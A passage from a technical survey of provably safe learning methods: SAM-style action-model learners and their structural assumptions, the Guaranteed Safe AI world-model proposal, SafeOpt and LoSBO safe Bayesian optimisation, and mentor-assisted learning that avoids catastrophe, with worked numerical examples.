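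Failures can far outnumber the unusual cases. Suppose that everyone starts without the key or the code, and that every recorded plan begins by fetching the key or looking up the code. The learned model treats this step as unnecessary, so a planner that looks for short plans leaves it out. Every plan then fails at the door, even though the new problems are exactly like the old ones. Neither ε nor δ limits such failures, because they describe how often the model allows plans like the recorded ones, and the planner may choose a different plan.

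The convex hull can fail in the same way. Suppose an action is possible only when x is at most 1 or at least 3, as with a machine that vibrates too much at medium speeds. Successful records at x = 0 and x = 4 give a hull from 0 to 4, so the model allows x = 2, where the action fails. More successful records never correct this, because adding points to a hull cannot shrink it.

A user who suspects an either-or condition can let the learner consider a wider class of conditions. If SAM starts with all conditions of the form "this literal or that one", it keeps "key or code" after seeing both records at the door. For 100 literals, however, this raises the bound of Juba and colleagues from 2,258 trajectories to about 241,000. Even then, if a badge also opens the door, one record for each of the three methods is enough to make this learner allow a person with none of them.

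For numeric conditions, the user of N-SAM must supply the highest power that the preconditions may contain. If the user allows only first powers, the model for this action is unsafe because it permits x = 2. If the user allows squares, the condition on x becomes x² − 4x + 3 ≥ 0, which is linear in x and x². The records are then the points (0, 0) and (4, 16), and the model correctly forbids x = 2 because (2, 4) does not lie on the line between them. However, if x is the only variable, all possible points lie on a parabola, and no point on a parabola lies in the convex hull of the others. The learner therefore never generalises for this action and allows only the values it has already seen, as with the examples on a circle.

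### What successful records can refute

Successful actions alone can never refute SAM's assumption that preconditions are a list of literals, or the assumption that the states where an action works form a convex set. An empty list allows the action in every state, so it fits any record of successes, whatever the real preconditions are. The set of all states is also convex, so a convex condition always fits too. A gap in the records can at most raise suspicion. If a thousand recorded speeds include none between 1 and 3, that range may be dangerous, or the operators may have had no use for it.

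Effects are different because they appear directly in the records. Aineto and Scala track two limits on each action's effects. The effects must include every literal that the action ever changed from false to true, and they can include only literals that were true after every recorded use. Suppose one patient has a reaction to the flu medicine and another does not. The first limit then requires the reaction to be an effect and the second rules it out, so no fixed list of effects fits. Aineto and Scala call this a collapse, and it means that either the records contain errors or the real model lies outside the class the learner considers. SAM would not detect a collapse because it never uses the "not an effect" rule, but a user could easily add the check.

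A collapse does not show which assumption failed. The reaction may depend on the patient's blood type or on chance. If two records have exactly the same starting state and action but different outcomes, the cause must be chance, an unrecorded fact or an error.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. If a robot's grip slips in 1% of attempts, 60 recorded attempts have a 55% chance of including no slip. It takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a slip. When outcomes vary by chance, the appropriate learner is Juba and Stern's SAM+, which has a weaker guarantee.

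Data can also refute the assumption that effects are linear, but only after the first few records. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is the square of its speed in km/h, divided by 200. The car needs 8 metres at 40 km/h and 32 metres at 80 km/h. A straight line through these two records predicts 20 metres at 60 km/h, where the real distance is 18, but it takes a third record to reveal the error. In general, a linear formula in n variables fits any n + 1 sufficiently varied records perfectly, whatever the real effect is. N-SAM begins to allow an action at this same number of records, so the perfect fit at that point is no evidence that the effect is linear.

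Data can sometimes check the limit on the size of antecedents. Suppose a reaction requires three facts together, but the user has set Conditional-SAM's limit to one. If the records include a patient who had the reaction, as well as patients who had each fact alone and no reaction, then no candidate antecedent is left, which reveals the mistake. The mistake can't be detected if no recorded patient had the reaction.

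### What a failed action adds

A failed attempt can show that a safe learner's assumptions are false, though it does not allow the learner to permit more. In the setting Aineto and Scala study, a failure is a record of a state and an action with no following state. If someone with neither key nor code tries the door and fails, no list of literals fits all three records. In the machine example, a failure at x = 2 likewise proves that the region is not convex.

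A failed action can contradict the assumptions about preconditions only if the learned model allows the action in that state. If the model forbids it there, the model is itself a member of the assumed class that is consistent with the failure and all the successes. Testing the assumptions therefore means carrying out actions that the supposedly safe model allows, and accepting that some may fail. This may be acceptable in a simulator or under supervision, but it is the risk that safe learning was meant to avoid.

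Such tests give only statistical assurance. If 59 random attempts at allowed actions all succeed, a user can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such attempts would fail. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 attempts, all successful. The bound also holds only for the mix of states in the test, so safety now also depends on states in use following the same distribution.

Aineto and Scala's algorithm, VSLAM, finishes learning when the strictest and loosest preconditions that fit the data are the same. But this proves that it has found the real precondition only if that precondition is a list of literals. If having the key and knowing the code were the only facts in the world, the two successes at the door would rule out every list except the empty one, and VSLAM would finish by wrongly concluding that opening the door has no preconditions.

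When the assumptions hold, the learner can use failures to tighten the loose model. Suppose every recorded loading took place with the truck and the package at the loading location and the package not yet on board. This gives three candidate preconditions. If an attempt then fails with the truck at the loading location and the package elsewhere, only one candidate was false, so the package's location must be a real precondition. If the truck had been elsewhere too, the learner would know only that at least one of the two locations matters.

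Aineto and Scala produced failures by trying random actions in the states that successful plans passed through. This gave 882 failures and 66 successes in Blocks, and 166 failures and 64 successes in Satellite. They scored the strict and the loose model by how well each separated possible from impossible actions. The loose model generally scored higher at first, but the strict one overtook it as more records were added. The strict model did particularly well in Blocks, where most attempts fail, while the loose one did well in Miconic and Satellite. These domains satisfy the assumption about preconditions, so the experiments don't show how quickly failures would reveal that the assumption was false in a domain that violated it.

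A failure in testing may also be hard to trace. For example, Jewett and colleagues found a few impossible cases in their Citycar test of Conditional-SAM, but only because they had the real model for comparison.

### When one object fills two parameters

SAM requires each object to fill a single parameter, a condition Juba and colleagues call injective action binding. To see why this matters, consider an action that flies a plane from airport X to airport Y. On a sightseeing flight, the plane takes off from and lands at the same airport, A, which then owes a fee. The fee could result from the departure, the arrival or both, so the learner doesn't know whether to attach this effect to X, Y or both.

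Another record may settle whether the departure or the arrival caused the fee after the sightseeing flight. Suppose a plane flies from A to B when A already owes a fee and B does not, and B still owes nothing afterwards. Arrivals then do not cause fees, so the sightseeing flight's fee must have come from its departure, even though the second flight changed no fees.

Extended SAM (E-SAM) draws such conclusions in three steps:

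1. It records every effect it cannot assign to one parameter as an either-or statement, such as "the fee belongs to X or to Y".
2. It removes the possibilities that other records rule out. If only one is left, the effect is certain.
3. For the statements that remain open, it creates several versions of the action, each restricted to cases where the result is certain.

If the second flight were missing from the records, E-SAM would create two versions of the flying action. One covers only flights that return to the same airport and predicts a fee there. The other covers flights between different airports but requires that both airports already owe a fee, so the flight cannot change which airports owe one. A planner uses these versions, and a simple translation turns them back into the original action in the finished plan.

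Juba and colleagues prove that E-SAM's model is safe and that no model that can be proven safe from the records allows more. Learning is fast, but creating all the versions can take exponential time. To avoid this step, they suggest giving the open statements directly to a conformant planner.

Repeated objects are easy to detect, unlike either-or preconditions. A user only has to check whether any recorded action includes the same object twice, and can then choose between SAM and E-SAM without guessing about the domain.

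### Errors in the records

SAM deletes a precondition after a single record that contradicts it, so one misreading can make the model unsafe. Suppose a sensor fails to detect that the truck is at the loading place in one of every 1,000 loadings. Collecting more of these noisy records makes the model less safe, because the chance that SAM has deleted this precondition rises from 6% after 60 loadings to 63% after 1,000.

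The misreading also creates a false effect. The truck appears absent before the loading and present afterwards, so SAM concludes that loading brings the truck to the package. A planner could then "load" a distant package to get the truck there. If the truck had just driven to the loading place, the misread state would contradict the records of other drives, and the check for collapse would reveal an error. But if loading was the first action of the plan, nothing contradicts the misreading.

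Juba and colleagues expect that their method can be extended to handle random, independent misreadings if every fact has the same error rate or the user knows each fact's rate. They base this on earlier extensions of Valiant's elimination algorithm, which SAM resembles. Safety would then hold only with high probability, because any combination of misreadings can occur by chance.

They doubt that safe learning is possible if actions have random outcomes and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts. Suppose a fact is recorded in 98% of successful loadings. The records would look the same whether the fact is a real precondition that the sensor misses 2% of the time or has nothing to do with loading and just tends to be true when loading happens.

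### Rounding errors

The proof that N-SAM is safe assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, the model may predict slightly more fuel than the truck really has, and the next drive may then start just below the real minimum. Mordoch and colleagues therefore add two conditions. Every number the model predicts after a single action must be within ε of the real value, where ε is a size of error, not a share of problems. Every recorded use of an action must also have taken place at least ℓ · ε inside the real boundary, where ℓ is the largest number of steps in a plan.

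Suppose a drive requires at least 10 litres of fuel, ε is 0.001 litres and plans have up to 50 steps. Every recorded drive must then have started with at least 10.05 litres. Any average of these starting states also has at least 10.05 litres, so the whole hull lies at least 0.05 litres inside the boundary. If the predicted fuel level is off by at most 0.05 litres, the drive is still possible.

The margin works as long as errors from different steps only add up. If an action doubles a quantity, it also doubles any error in it. After ten such actions, the error can exceed 1,000 · ε, so a margin of 10 · ε would be too small.

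A user also can't check the margin from the records, because the real boundary is unknown. If one of the recorded drives started with exactly 10 litres, the condition is false, but the record looks like any other success. A learner could instead shrink its own hull by ℓ · ε on every side without knowing the real boundary, but this would make the model stricter and eliminate the flat hulls that N-SAM* builds from a few records.

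Even with a sufficient margin, Mordoch and colleagues guarantee success only for goals without numeric conditions. A plan can always miss a goal such as "exactly 20 litres left" by a tiny amount. Some of the Farmland plans in the NOAM study failed this way.

Mordoch and colleagues repeated their Zenotravel experiment with one, two, four and eight decimal places to see how much precision matters. Eight places brought no noticeable improvement over four. But in this experiment and the main ones, the planners and the plan checker all accepted deviations of up to 0.1, so the plans were shown to work only within that tolerance.

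### Proofs about AI systems depend on a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes similar guarantees for AI systems in general. In this approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves either that the system meets the specification or that the probability of violating it is below some bound. The proof applies to the real world only to the extent that the world model is accurate, just as SAM's safety theorem applies only if its structural conditions hold.

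They prefer this approach to testing because test results depend on the mix of situations. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without an intervention, its failure rate under the same conditions is probably low (below about three failures per million miles, with 95% confidence). But other drivers may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars, and then the estimate may no longer hold. A proof based on a world model can cover situations that never came up in testing, but only if the model is right about them.

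Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if developers succeeded in building them.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings people cannot inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to specific models made by people |
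| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the system must meet its specification in every possible world |

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. This may be impossible for complicated systems such as the economy, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to use machine learning. Language models could write the world model as a program that people can read, or neural networks could estimate how probable each of many possible models is, given the data. Learned models tend to be confidently wrong in new situations, and keeping many models should help with this.

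The door example shows a limit of keeping many models. In the world with two facts, a learner that considers only lists of literals would assign 100% probability to the wrong model, which has no preconditions, because no other list fits. An expert who audited that model would probably notice at once that it requires neither a key nor a code, an error that successful records cannot expose.

One objection to this approach is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For an ε of 0.1%, this is 99% over ten steps but only 37% over 1,000. The mathematics is sound, but the value of ε still has to be justified, and past successes may be weak evidence of how often the model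 will be wrong in new situations.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would show that accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an AI system might predict the world well without anyone being able to turn its knowledge into a model that people can audit. They accept that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for models of human behaviour, and propose listing a range of possible human actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. Safe learners use the same rule when they allow only what every model that fits the data allows. In both cases, a wider range leaves fewer actions that anyone can prove safe.

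The most general defense of using a world model is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because outsiders can examine and dispute the assumptions, but an explicit assumption can still be false.

In 2024, proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over much of it. By late 2026, AI systems had become far better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This makes the verifier more realistic, but a proof shows only what follows from a world model, so making that model accurate is probably the harder problem now.

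Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to check the world model while the system runs. If observations contradict the model, a simpler backup controller takes over, with a more limited specification and weaker assumptions about its surroundings. For a self-driving car, this controller might bring the car to a safe stop, since switching off the main system in traffic would be dangerous. Users of a learned action model could likewise compare each new state with the predicted one. They would discover the error about the door when the door failed to open. That may be soon enough for a delivery robot that can go back for the key, but too late for nano-bots in a patient's body that cannot replan.

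## Learning by trial: safe exploration and asking for help

N-SAM and most of the other safe learners work from records that someone else collected. When an engineer tunes a new robot or a doctor adjusts a patient's treatment, there may be no such records, so the learner has to try things out on the real system. RAMP and NOAM also gather data by acting, but they allow some actions to fail. If even one failure would be unacceptable, the learner can start from a setting that already works and change it in small steps, or it can ask a supervisor when a situation is unfamiliar.

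### How SafeOpt certifies an untried setting

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system while requiring every setting it tries to perform at or above a threshold h. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which saves trials by keeping a statistical model of how well each setting performs. In one application, the settings control electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord, where a bad choice can be painful.

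The user has to supply one setting that is certainly safe and a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast performance can change from one setting to the next. The statistical model is a Gaussian process. It gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every setting, and the standard deviation grows with distance from the settings already tried. The error bars extend a certain number of standard deviations to either side of the estimate. Each round has four steps:

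1. Update the estimates and error bars with the latest measurement.
2. For each setting x in the safe set, take the lower end of its error bar, ℓ(x). Add every setting x′ for which ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two settings.
3. Find the safe settings that could still be the best one, and those that might enlarge the safe set.
4. Among these, try the setting with the widest error bar.

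Suppose performance must stay above 50 and changes by at most 10 points per unit of the setting. A trial at setting 5 gives an error bar from 72 to 88. The lower end is 22 points above the threshold, so every setting within 2.2 units of 5 is safe, from 2.8 to 7.2. If SafeOpt then tries 7.2 and gets an error bar from 64 to 76, the margin of 14 points extends the safe set to 8.6. Repeating a trial can also extend the safe set, because it shortens the error bar and raises its lower end.

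If performance drops below 50 between settings 10 and 12, SafeOpt never tries 13, which would have been excellent. Sui and colleagues therefore judge SafeOpt against the best setting a safe learner could reach from the same start.

If the error bar at x contains the true performance f(x), then x′ is safe, because f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. This guarantee depends on L and on the error bars containing the true function.

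### A bound in the trillions

Sui and colleagues prove that after enough trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt has tried only safe settings and can name one whose performance is within ε of the best reachable one. (Here ε is an error in performance, not a share of problems.) Enough means the smallest t for which

t / (β · γ) ≥ C · (R + 1) / ε²

R is the number of reachable settings, C depends on the noise, and γ measures how much t trials can reveal about the function. The error bars extend √β standard deviations each way, where

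β = 2B + 300 · γ · ln³(t/δ)

and B is a bound on the function's complexity.

The number of variables matters mainly through R. SafeOpt works on a grid, and with 50 values per variable the grid has 50 points for one variable, 2,500 for two and 125,000 for three. If all the points are reachable, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, the formula requires at least 370 billion trials for one variable, 27 trillion for two and 1.9 quadrillion for three. The formula's full values are higher, because these figures leave out B and hold γ at its value after a single trial.

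Sui and colleagues tested their SafeOpt method on a grid of 2,500 points and stopped after 100 trials. By then it had usually come close to the best reachable setting and had hardly ever tried an unsafe one. Results were similar on data from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, and on movie ratings, where an unsafe choice was a movie the user would rate below average. However, researchers at King's College London report that SafeOpt missed its safety requirement on movie data. Another method, D-SAFE-BOCP, kept the share of unsafe movies within a limit chosen in advance, a weaker requirement than avoiding them all.

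### Error bars that are too narrow

With the same noise and δ, the formula for β makes the error bars extend at least 136 standard deviations in each direction at the first trial. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually a fixed width of 2, 3 or 4 standard deviations. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applies SafeOpt to the controller of a small drone, is one example. A fixed width often works, but the safety theorem no longer applies.

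A newer formula solves part of the problem by setting the width to the function's complexity plus a term for the noise. In experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, the complexity was 10 and the noise term stayed below 1.4 over 20 trials, so a valid width was about 11.

The complexity of the unknown function is its norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is large for functions that vary strongly or rapidly. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing this norm and found none that would let an engineer derive an upper bound from realistic knowledge about a machine. Some require exact values of the function and still give only lower bounds.

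To see what happens when the bound is wrong, the researchers generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and ran each method 10,000 times on each function. In the table, a run "never starts" if the error bars are too wide to certify any new setting. Performance is scaled so that 0% is the safety threshold and 100% is the best possible setting.

| Method | Runs that never start | Runs with an unsafe trial | Same, for the worst function | Final performance |
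|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, fixed width of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

The worst function matters more than the average, since a user has one function and doesn't know which kind it is. As with a learned action model, there are two risks. Underestimating the norm makes trials unsafe, and overestimating it leaves the learner stuck at its starting point.

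Like the norm, a Gaussian process's length scale, the distance over which results resemble each other, can be set wrongly. When Fiedler and colleagues set it four times too large, unsafe trials appeared again. Their frequency is unclear because the paper reports 12.57% for all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case.

### Safety from a speed limit alone

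LoSBO, the repair that Fiedler and colleagues propose, does not use the error bars for safety at all. It needs only L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After measuring y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

In the earlier example, a measurement of 80 with noise of at most 3 means the true performance is at least 77, so every setting within 2.7 units of the measured one is safe. If L and E are correct, this is certain, not just highly probable. The Gaussian process now only affects which safe setting is tried next, so the user can adjust its error bars freely.

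LoSBO's zero in the table follows from this proof. The researchers calculated L from the true function and added 10%, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when L is wrong. They argue that engineers are at least used to this kind of number. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Estimating L from trials would be circular, because those trials would already have to be safe.

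LoSBO has no proof that it finds the best reachable setting, and its inventors suspect that it explores badly in some unusual cases. It also uses SafeOpt's grid, which becomes impractical with more than about three variables. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching inside the ball of safe settings around each trial.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm but estimates it from data. The algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, calculates the norm of each, and uses one of the largest as the bound. With 93 random functions, for example, the second-largest norm gives 95% confidence that the bound is high enough with a probability of 95%. A neural network's estimate can raise the bound further. The method outperformed earlier ones in robot simulations and on a real inverted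 pendulum, a rod that a controller must balance upright.

The proof assumes that the real function's norm is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. The user chooses how to generate those functions, and they may not resemble the real one. If the machine's performance drops sharply in a region that no trial has reached, the estimate of the norm can be too low. Users no longer have to guess the norm themselves, but they still rely on an assumption that safe trials may not be able to disprove.

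### Why a learner can't stop asking

In some problems, the learner has no safe neighbourhood to start from. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that faces a new situation in each of T rounds. It either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows the right one. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The learner never observes the probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

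Plaut and colleagues want a learner whose chance of survival approaches the mentor's as T grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks a question falls to zero. They assume that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the loss in safety is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even under this assumption and with a perfectly safe mentor, any learner whose share of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Their proof divides the range of situations from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and slightly dangerous in the middle, so it stays within the limit L. An answer in one section gives no information about any other.

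Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 20,000 sections and 1,000 questions. At least 95% of the sections never get a question, so the learner has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. That makes roughly 475,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of 1 in 80,000. The learner has about a 0.3% chance of surviving, while the mentor always survives.

The proof uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. Such a number exists whenever the share of rounds with a question falls to zero. If there were fewer than 1,000 sections, the learner could ask once in each, and if there were a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that the learner would probably survive.

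### When rare questions are enough

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily irregular. Plaut and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the mentor's policy, the rule that gives an action for each situation, belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. An example is the class of rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than c metres", where c is unknown.

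A class can be called learnable if it has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an adversary can force on a good learner. It can also be called learnable if it has a finite VC dimension, which means that its policies can't produce every pattern of actions on arbitrarily large sets of situations. With a finite VC dimension, the situations must also be spread out so that no tiny region is too likely. The braking rule needs this extra condition because an adversary could otherwise keep choosing distances closer and closer to c.

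The learner combines two habits:

- It asks at random times and uses the answers to work out which policies in the class match the mentor. This keeps the number of wrong actions low.
- Before acting on its own, it looks for an earlier situation in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. If none is close enough, it asks. This keeps the cost of each wrong action low.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, make questions become rare faster. If all constants are set to 1 and logarithms are dropped, a learner facing a million rounds and situations described by a single number asks about 32,000 random questions and makes about 32 mistakes. It counts a situation as familiar if it is within 0.001 of a known one, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.1%, or about 3% in total. Checking for unfamiliar situations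 adds only about 1,000 questions.

When n numbers describe each situation, the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question falls with the number of rounds, T, as T^(−1/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and T^(−1/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. The added risk, compared with the mentor's, falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) in the 2024 paper and T^(−1/(2n+2)) in the 2025 one. The table applies these rates to a million rounds, with the same simplifications.

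| Numbers per situation | Questions, 2024 | Added risk, 2024 | Questions and added risk, 2025 | Rounds until both fall to 10%, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 2 | 25% | 6% | 10% | 1 million |
| 5 | 53% | 28% | 32% | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 72% | 52% | 53% | 10²² |

As with the convex hull, covering a high-dimensional space takes an enormous number of examples. But these rates are upper bounds for particular algorithms, so a learner may do better in an ordinary domain.

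### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The 2024 result concerns only survival. A learner that also has to achieve something faces what the 2025 paper calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two untried actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the learner cannot tell which is which. Much of the earlier theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable or that someone regularly resets the learner. Some of it compares the learner's performance only with what was still possible after its mistakes, so a learner in Hell counts as successful because every action there is equally bad.

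In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues compare the learner's rewards with those the mentor would have collected from the same start. They show that any method that solves the survival problem also solves this one. In the proof, they treat a step that leads somewhere the mentor would not have gone as a catastrophe. If the total added risk of such steps is r, the learner loses at most r · T in rewards by ending up in worse situations, since each round gives a reward of at most 1. It loses at most another r by choosing worse actions in the situations it does reach. The average loss per round therefore falls to zero as r does.

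According to Plaut and colleagues, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with irreversible errors and infinitely many states. Earlier results with a mentor required a finite number of states, which let the learner eventually ask about every one. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a learner with a reckless mentor will be about as reckless.

The researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It is slow to compute and requires a known policy class. It also requires a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar ones.

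### Asking too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, show how hard it is to build such a detector. They used CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the test levels, served as the mentor.

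The researchers tried five ways of asking when the agent was unsure about its next action, and two that used an anomaly detector to find unusual scenes. Over 1,000 levels, all of them beat an agent without help. But asking at random times worked better than asking when unsure, and about as well as using the anomaly detector. The agent that asked when unsure mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin.

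Trinh and colleagues showed that better timing was possible by training a separate program on the test levels to decide when to ask. It asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and it solved far more levels. The original agent probably couldn't do this because its internal representation left out the coin, which had never mattered in training. Two scenes that differed only in the coin's position were almost identical in that representation, although they required different actions. The theorem's guarantee would not apply here, because it depends on similar situations requiring similar actions.

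*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) addresses a milder problem. Its agent learns to recognise states it can't get out of by itself, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and calls a person if it enters one. In simulated control tasks, the agent needed fewer trials and fewer interventions than earlier methods. It still gets stuck while learning what to avoid, so the method suits accidents that a person can put right.

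### What choosing one's own data changes

A learner that runs its own trials can go beyond its records. SafeOpt measures how far each result is above the safety threshold, then uses this margin and the Lipschitz constant L to calculate how far it can safely go. N-SAM never allows a value outside the convex hull of the values it has observed, because a successful action shows only that the action was possible. A recorded drive that also listed the leftover fuel would provide a similar margin, but N-SAM has no counterpart to L, so it could not use it.

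Conditional-SAM has to forbid an action in any combination of facts it has not seen, so it cannot solve a problem that needs the action there. A learner with a mentor can instead ask for help and continue. An adversary who spreads the problems over thousands of rare cases can still force the learner to ask thousands of questions, but the learner does not have to refuse those problems.

The drawback of learning by trial is that mistakes happen during learning. SAM can learn from any number of plans, and an expert can inspect its model, before anyone relies on it. SafeOpt relies on its model from the first trial. It also deliberately tries uncertain settings that could enlarge the safe set, and some of these may be unsafe if the error bars are too narrow.

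The conditions for safety are also more demanding. SAM needs preconditions to have a certain form, while SafeOpt also needs correct values for L and the norm. SafeOpt's δ covers both unsafe trials and incomplete learning. For some classes of mentor policies, safety also depends on how situations are distributed, because the proven limit on the added risk gets worse when situations concentrate in a small region.

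Recorded data could reduce how much these methods must learn by asking or by trial. Plaut and colleagues expect that a learner given an initial set of records would ask far fewer questions, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking. For SafeOpt, past trials that stayed above the threshold could supply a larger starting set, and their measurements would narrow the error bars before the first new trial.
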